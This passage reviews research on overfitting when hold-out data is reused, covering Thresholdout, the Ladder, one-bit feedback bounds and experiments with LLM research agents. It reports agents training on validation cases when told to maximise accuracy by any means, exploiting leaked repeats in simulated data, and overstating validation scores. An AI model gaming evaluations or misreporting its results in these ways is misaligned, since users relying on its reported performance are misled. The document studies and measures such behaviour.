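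Ordinary analysis can have the same effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, ran an experiment modelled on Freedman's regressions. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 hold-out cases, each with 10,000 random predictors and a coin-flip label. They simulated an analyst who kept a predictor only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. A classifier that combined the votes of up to 500 of these predictors had over 63% accuracy on the hold-out, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

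Checking each predictor on the hold-out lets the hold-out labels help choose the predictors, just as the test patients' diagnoses helped choose the genes in the cancer studies. About 500 of the 10,000 useless predictors will pass the check by chance, and combining their slight correlations with the labels gives a hold-out accuracy of 63%. With 1,000 hold-out cases, the correlations would be about three times as large, and the analyst would report an accuracy of about 86%.

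The inflation occurs whether or not the data contain a real signal, so it matters most when the real gains are small. When Dwork and colleagues weakly correlated 20 predictors with the label, the best possible accuracy was about 61%, lower than the hold-out accuracy they had measured on pure noise.

### The reusable hold-out

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the hold-out. The analyst can use the training data freely but can ask about the hold-out only through the algorithm:

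1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy. The algorithm computes its average on the training set and on the hold-out.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little random noise, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the hold-out average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
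4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person in the data. If no answer depends much on any single hold-out case, an analyst can't fit the peculiarities of those cases. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hold-out, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

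Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment on random labels, and it still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 predictors carried a signal. But the formal guarantee applies only to very large hold-out sets. For 50 questions, a budget of seven and answers accurate to within five points, the theorem requires about 36 million cases. Dwork and colleagues used lower settings than their proof needs and say the proven values are not meant for direct use.

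The threshold is also a problem when signals are weak. With a threshold of 0.04, the algorithm may return a training score four points too high, which could be more than the whole signal.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboards of prediction contests, where a contestant mainly needs to know the score of the best submission so far. Its rule is simple:

1. Score each new submission on the hidden labels.
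2. If its error is lower than the best error so far by more than a set step, publish the new error, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise publish the old best error again.

On the Ladder, a contestant who submits random guesses gets the same score back almost every time and so learns almost nothing. Model errors lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.01 the published score can change only about 100 times, regardless of the number of submissions. When submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the upper bound on the Ladder's error grows by at most about a quarter.

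A fixed step is hard to choose in advance. Blum and Hardt's practical version sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission's errors and the previous best's. They replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle prediction contest and got nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from their simulated attack.

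They also suggest why overfitting to a hold-out is sometimes mild even without such an algorithm. Analysts who use the hold-out only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

### A guarantee for 50 queries

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback to a single bit. After each query the agent learns only whether its model beat the best so far. They allow 50 queries and stop after seven improvements, on a validation set of 5,000 cases. Their guarantee comes from counting the possible histories:

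1. Fix the training data and the agent's random choices. The only thing that can still vary is the sequence of answers, so each possible sequence leads to exactly one model.
2. The first model always counts as an improvement. The other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 queries, which allows 13,983,816 sequences for the seventh improvement.
3. The validation cases played no part in defining these 14 million models. For any one of them, the chance that its validation error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of validation cases.
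4. Allow a failure probability of 5%, split equally over the seven improvements, and choose ε so that even the sum over all 14 million models stays below that limit.

The result is

margin = √(ln(2 × 13,983,816 / (0.05 / 7)) / (2 × 5,000)) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. The same formula gives 2.4 points for the first model, before the agent has learned anything from the validation set. Because the number of histories enters through a logarithm, 14 million possible histories only double the margin.

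Ordinary numerical scores contain much more information. An accuracy measured on 5,000 cases can take 5,001 values, and counting every possible sequence of 50 such scores gives a margin of about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

A margin of 4.7 points is small next to the gains in many image or language tasks, but large next to a weak signal. Suppose returns follow a bell curve and the best possible forecast has an R² of 0.5%. That forecast has a correlation of 0.07 with the returns, and it correctly predicts whether a return will be above or below average 52.3% of the time. This is 2.3 points better than chance, about half the guaranteed margin.

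The table shows how ordinary luck and the margin shrink with more validation cases. Figures are in percentage points of accuracy, for comparison with a real signal worth 2.3 points.

| Validation cases | Typical luck of the best of 50 unrelated useless models | Guaranteed margin, one-bit feedback, seven improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 10.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
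| 500,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The luckiest of 50 useless models will usually score higher on 1,000 validation cases than a perfect forecast's true accuracy. The guarantee's margin has to cover the worst possible search, so it is about three times as large as the gain an ordinary search gets from luck. Reducing that margin to 2.3 points would take about 22,000 cases.

The cases must also be independent, and 5,000 monthly returns on one market would take more than 400 years to collect. Using many stocks from the same month, as in the study by Gu and colleagues, helps much less than adding the same number of independent cases.

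### Reused benchmarks did less harm than theory allows

Machine-learning researchers have long broken the rule against reusing test data, because whole fields compare models on the same public test sets. Bertran and colleagues describe two 2019 studies of the consequences. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure. Models scored lower on the new photographs, but those that did better on the old test sets mostly did better on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

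One explanation is that researchers submit similar models, which share most of their luck, as correlated trading strategies do.

Bertran and colleagues also cite a large 2025 reanalysis of automated searches over model settings. The searches often overfit to the validation score, usually mildly, but in some cases so severely that they chose settings worse than the defaults.

### Do agents overfit, or do they read noisy scores?

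Early results for agents looked worse. Toledo and colleagues (2025) tested agents on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle contests in which an agent earns a medal if it would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. When they chose each run's final model by test score instead of validation score, the share of runs that earned a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

That gap is an upper limit on the damage from validation. Choosing by test score, which no real user could do, also favors models that were lucky on the test set, so a gap would appear even if the agent had checked each model on the validation set only once.

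Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested whether agents were overfitting at all. In the earlier systems, each agent split the data as it liked and reported its own validation scores. AIRA2 takes both tasks away from the agent:

- A separate program splits the labelled data once, at random. Of the cases, 80% are for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final model.
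- The agents never see the labels of the two smaller sets. The program scores each candidate and returns only the number.
- The search never uses the set reserved for the final choice.

They ran both versions for three days on 30 contests. The table gives the average percentile rank, which is the share of human entrants the agent would have beaten.

| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
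| Agents split the data and score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed splits, hidden labels, separate final choice | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Two more days of search brought no improvement with self-scoring, whereas agents using the new protocol kept improving. Choosing the final model on the search data gave nearly the same result as choosing it on the untouched set, even though the agents had been optimising against the search data for days. If they had been overfitting that data, choosing on the untouched set should have given clearly better models. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the data, caused the earlier decline, though they add that true overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

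Some of the noise came from bugs in agents' scoring code, one of which gave perfect scores whatever the data. Scoring each candidate on a different split also makes comparisons much noisier. If two models' errors on the same cases have a correlation of 0.9, scoring both on one fixed split cuts the standard deviation of the difference between their scores by about two-thirds. With a new split for each model, a worse model can win because its cases were easier.

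A search that keeps a model because of a lucky split is also fitting noise, so the disagreement with the earlier work is partly about terminology. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because keeping the split fixed removes the luck that comes from the split but not the luck that comes from adaptive reuse. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed, but the two ways of choosing the final model gave similar results, which suggests that the separate selection set added little.

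### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues approached the question from another direction. If an agent's success depended on quirks of 5,000 particular validation cases, a very short description of its method could not carry that information. They tested this with three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling:

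1. An explorer searches for a good model, reading a validation score after each attempt.
2. A compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the winning method in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A reproducer gets only that description and the training data, and builds the model again.

They did this for 41 models, each of which had set a new best score during a search. For 38 of them, the reproducer's validation score came within 5% of the explorer's. Without a description, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the 32 tokens carried useful information. When one-bit feedback replaced the numerical scores, the explorer did as well or slightly better on held-out data on all eight tasks.

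To check that the method could detect overfitting, they then deliberately caused it. They told the explorers to maximise validation accuracy by any means and let them read the validation cases. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images. The explorers began to train on the validation data. Of 102 models, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than their score on held-out data, and none of the 38 kept that advantage when described in 128 tokens. The test also wrongly flagged six of the other 64 models.

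These results make heavy overfitting by ordinary agents unlikely on tasks of this kind, but they have limits. The experiment shows only that the test detects training on the validation cases, which is leakage and much easier to catch than the gradual overfitting that comes from repeatedly seeing scores. The short descriptions also give no useful guarantee in themselves, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, counting all possible 32-token messages gives a margin of about 20 points on 5,000 cases.

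The 5% tolerance is generous as well. For an image classifier with 94% accuracy, a reproduction 4.7 points worse would still pass. The test would be meaningless for a target like stock returns. If the best possible forecast has an R² of 0.5%, a forecast of zero has a squared error only 0.5% larger, so it would pass.

The tasks in these studies mostly have strong signals and large validation sets. Bertran and colleagues used 5,000 to 50,000 validation cases for classification, and their final models were 66% to 94% accurate, with the lowest accuracy on a task with 1,000 categories. Differences of several percentage points between good and bad methods are much larger than the gains that luck could produce over a few hundred tries.

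### Agents given pure noise

Chang Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested agents on simulated market returns, where the right answer is known. (This is not the Liu who studied the banks' strategies.) Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors, at most one of which actually predicted returns. It could run code and had 40 calls to try out models. It then had to say whether its forecast would beat the historical average over the next 360 months.

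For comparison, Liu ran a regression test on the eight predictors and the past year's average return, with a stricter threshold to account for the nine tries. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. In a second round, Liu added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to predict success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried.

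| | Says it will win, pure noise | Same, with the 5% rule | Says it will win, true R² of 1% | Same, with the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Regression test | 8% | n/a | 56% | n/a |

Without the rule, the agents found signals more often than the regression test did, but mostly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the regression test until it gave as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three agents was clearly better at detecting the real predictor. A smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, predicted success in 40% of comparable noise samples and 44% of those with a signal, so its predictions barely distinguished the two.

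The added sentence nearly eliminated false alarms but made two of the agents far too cautious. A regression test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have found about 25% of the real signals, compared with 6% for Sol and 15% for Terra. The agents' conclusions also depended on what Liu told them to expect. In a related experiment, Opus predicted success in 32% of samples after reading that such forecasts rarely work, and in 61% after reading that earlier research had found a real signal.

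Liu also tried using a fixed statistical test on the 360 held-out months to decide whether a signal was real. The test's false alarm rate was no more than 5%, but it detected only 25% to 28% of the real signals. Even a perfect forecast with an R² of 1% would pass such a test only about 60% of the time, because 360 months are too few to detect so weak a signal reliably.

These experiments measure how an agent judges its own search, not how much less reliable a fixed validation set becomes with repeated use. The simulations also favour the regression test, since the only real signal was a straight-line effect of one predictor, the kind of effect the test is designed to detect.

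An earlier version of the simulation drew the random part of returns from a limited pool, so sequences of returns repeated. Some agents' models used these repeats to forecast. The same sequences also appeared in the held-out months, so the models passed the hold-out test despite this leak.

### A validation year that pointed the wrong way

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, 2026) gave agents real data on futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. They hid the dates and contract names so that the language models could not use market history from their training data. The task was to use 178 predictors to rank the contracts by their return over the next 20 trading days. A good model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.11 to 0.13 with the actual ranking.

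In one set of experiments, agents designed their own validation. Of 162 runs that reported a validation score, 39 reported a correlation more than 0.2 above the one they later achieved. Most of these 39 had held out random days, so the overlapping 20-day returns leaked information from the training data into the validation data. Nearly all of the 115 runs that validated on a later period reported accurate scores, typically slightly below the eventual result. Of these, 59 had also tuned their models on that period, and none overstated its correlation by more than 0.037. In these experiments, searching against a validation set inflated scores much less than splitting the data badly.

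In another set, agents could submit models to a practice board covering about one year, before four further test years. The practice year happened to go against the pattern of the long training history. Across 361 models, the practice score had a correlation of −0.62 with the average score in the later years, so models that did better in practice tended to do worse afterwards. Eight agents reversed their predictions to suit the practice board and bet virtual money on them. Of the 25 bets on reversed predictions, 24 lost, compared with 16 of the 714 other bets.

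Neither the Ladder nor the reusable hold-out would have prevented this, because both assume that the validation cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on later. A single year contains only about a dozen separate 20-day periods, and all the contracts share the same market conditions, so even one evaluation on that year can mislead an agent.

Bencsik and colleagues run the platform, chose their analyses after seeing the results, and had only one market history. The link between practice and later scores held after they corrected for the number of tests they ran, but with a different practice year, better practice scores might well have predicted better later scores.

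Having several agents check each other adds little protection. When eight agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 worked separately from the same instructions, their daily results had an average correlation of 0.81, so together they carried about as much information as 1.2 independent agents.
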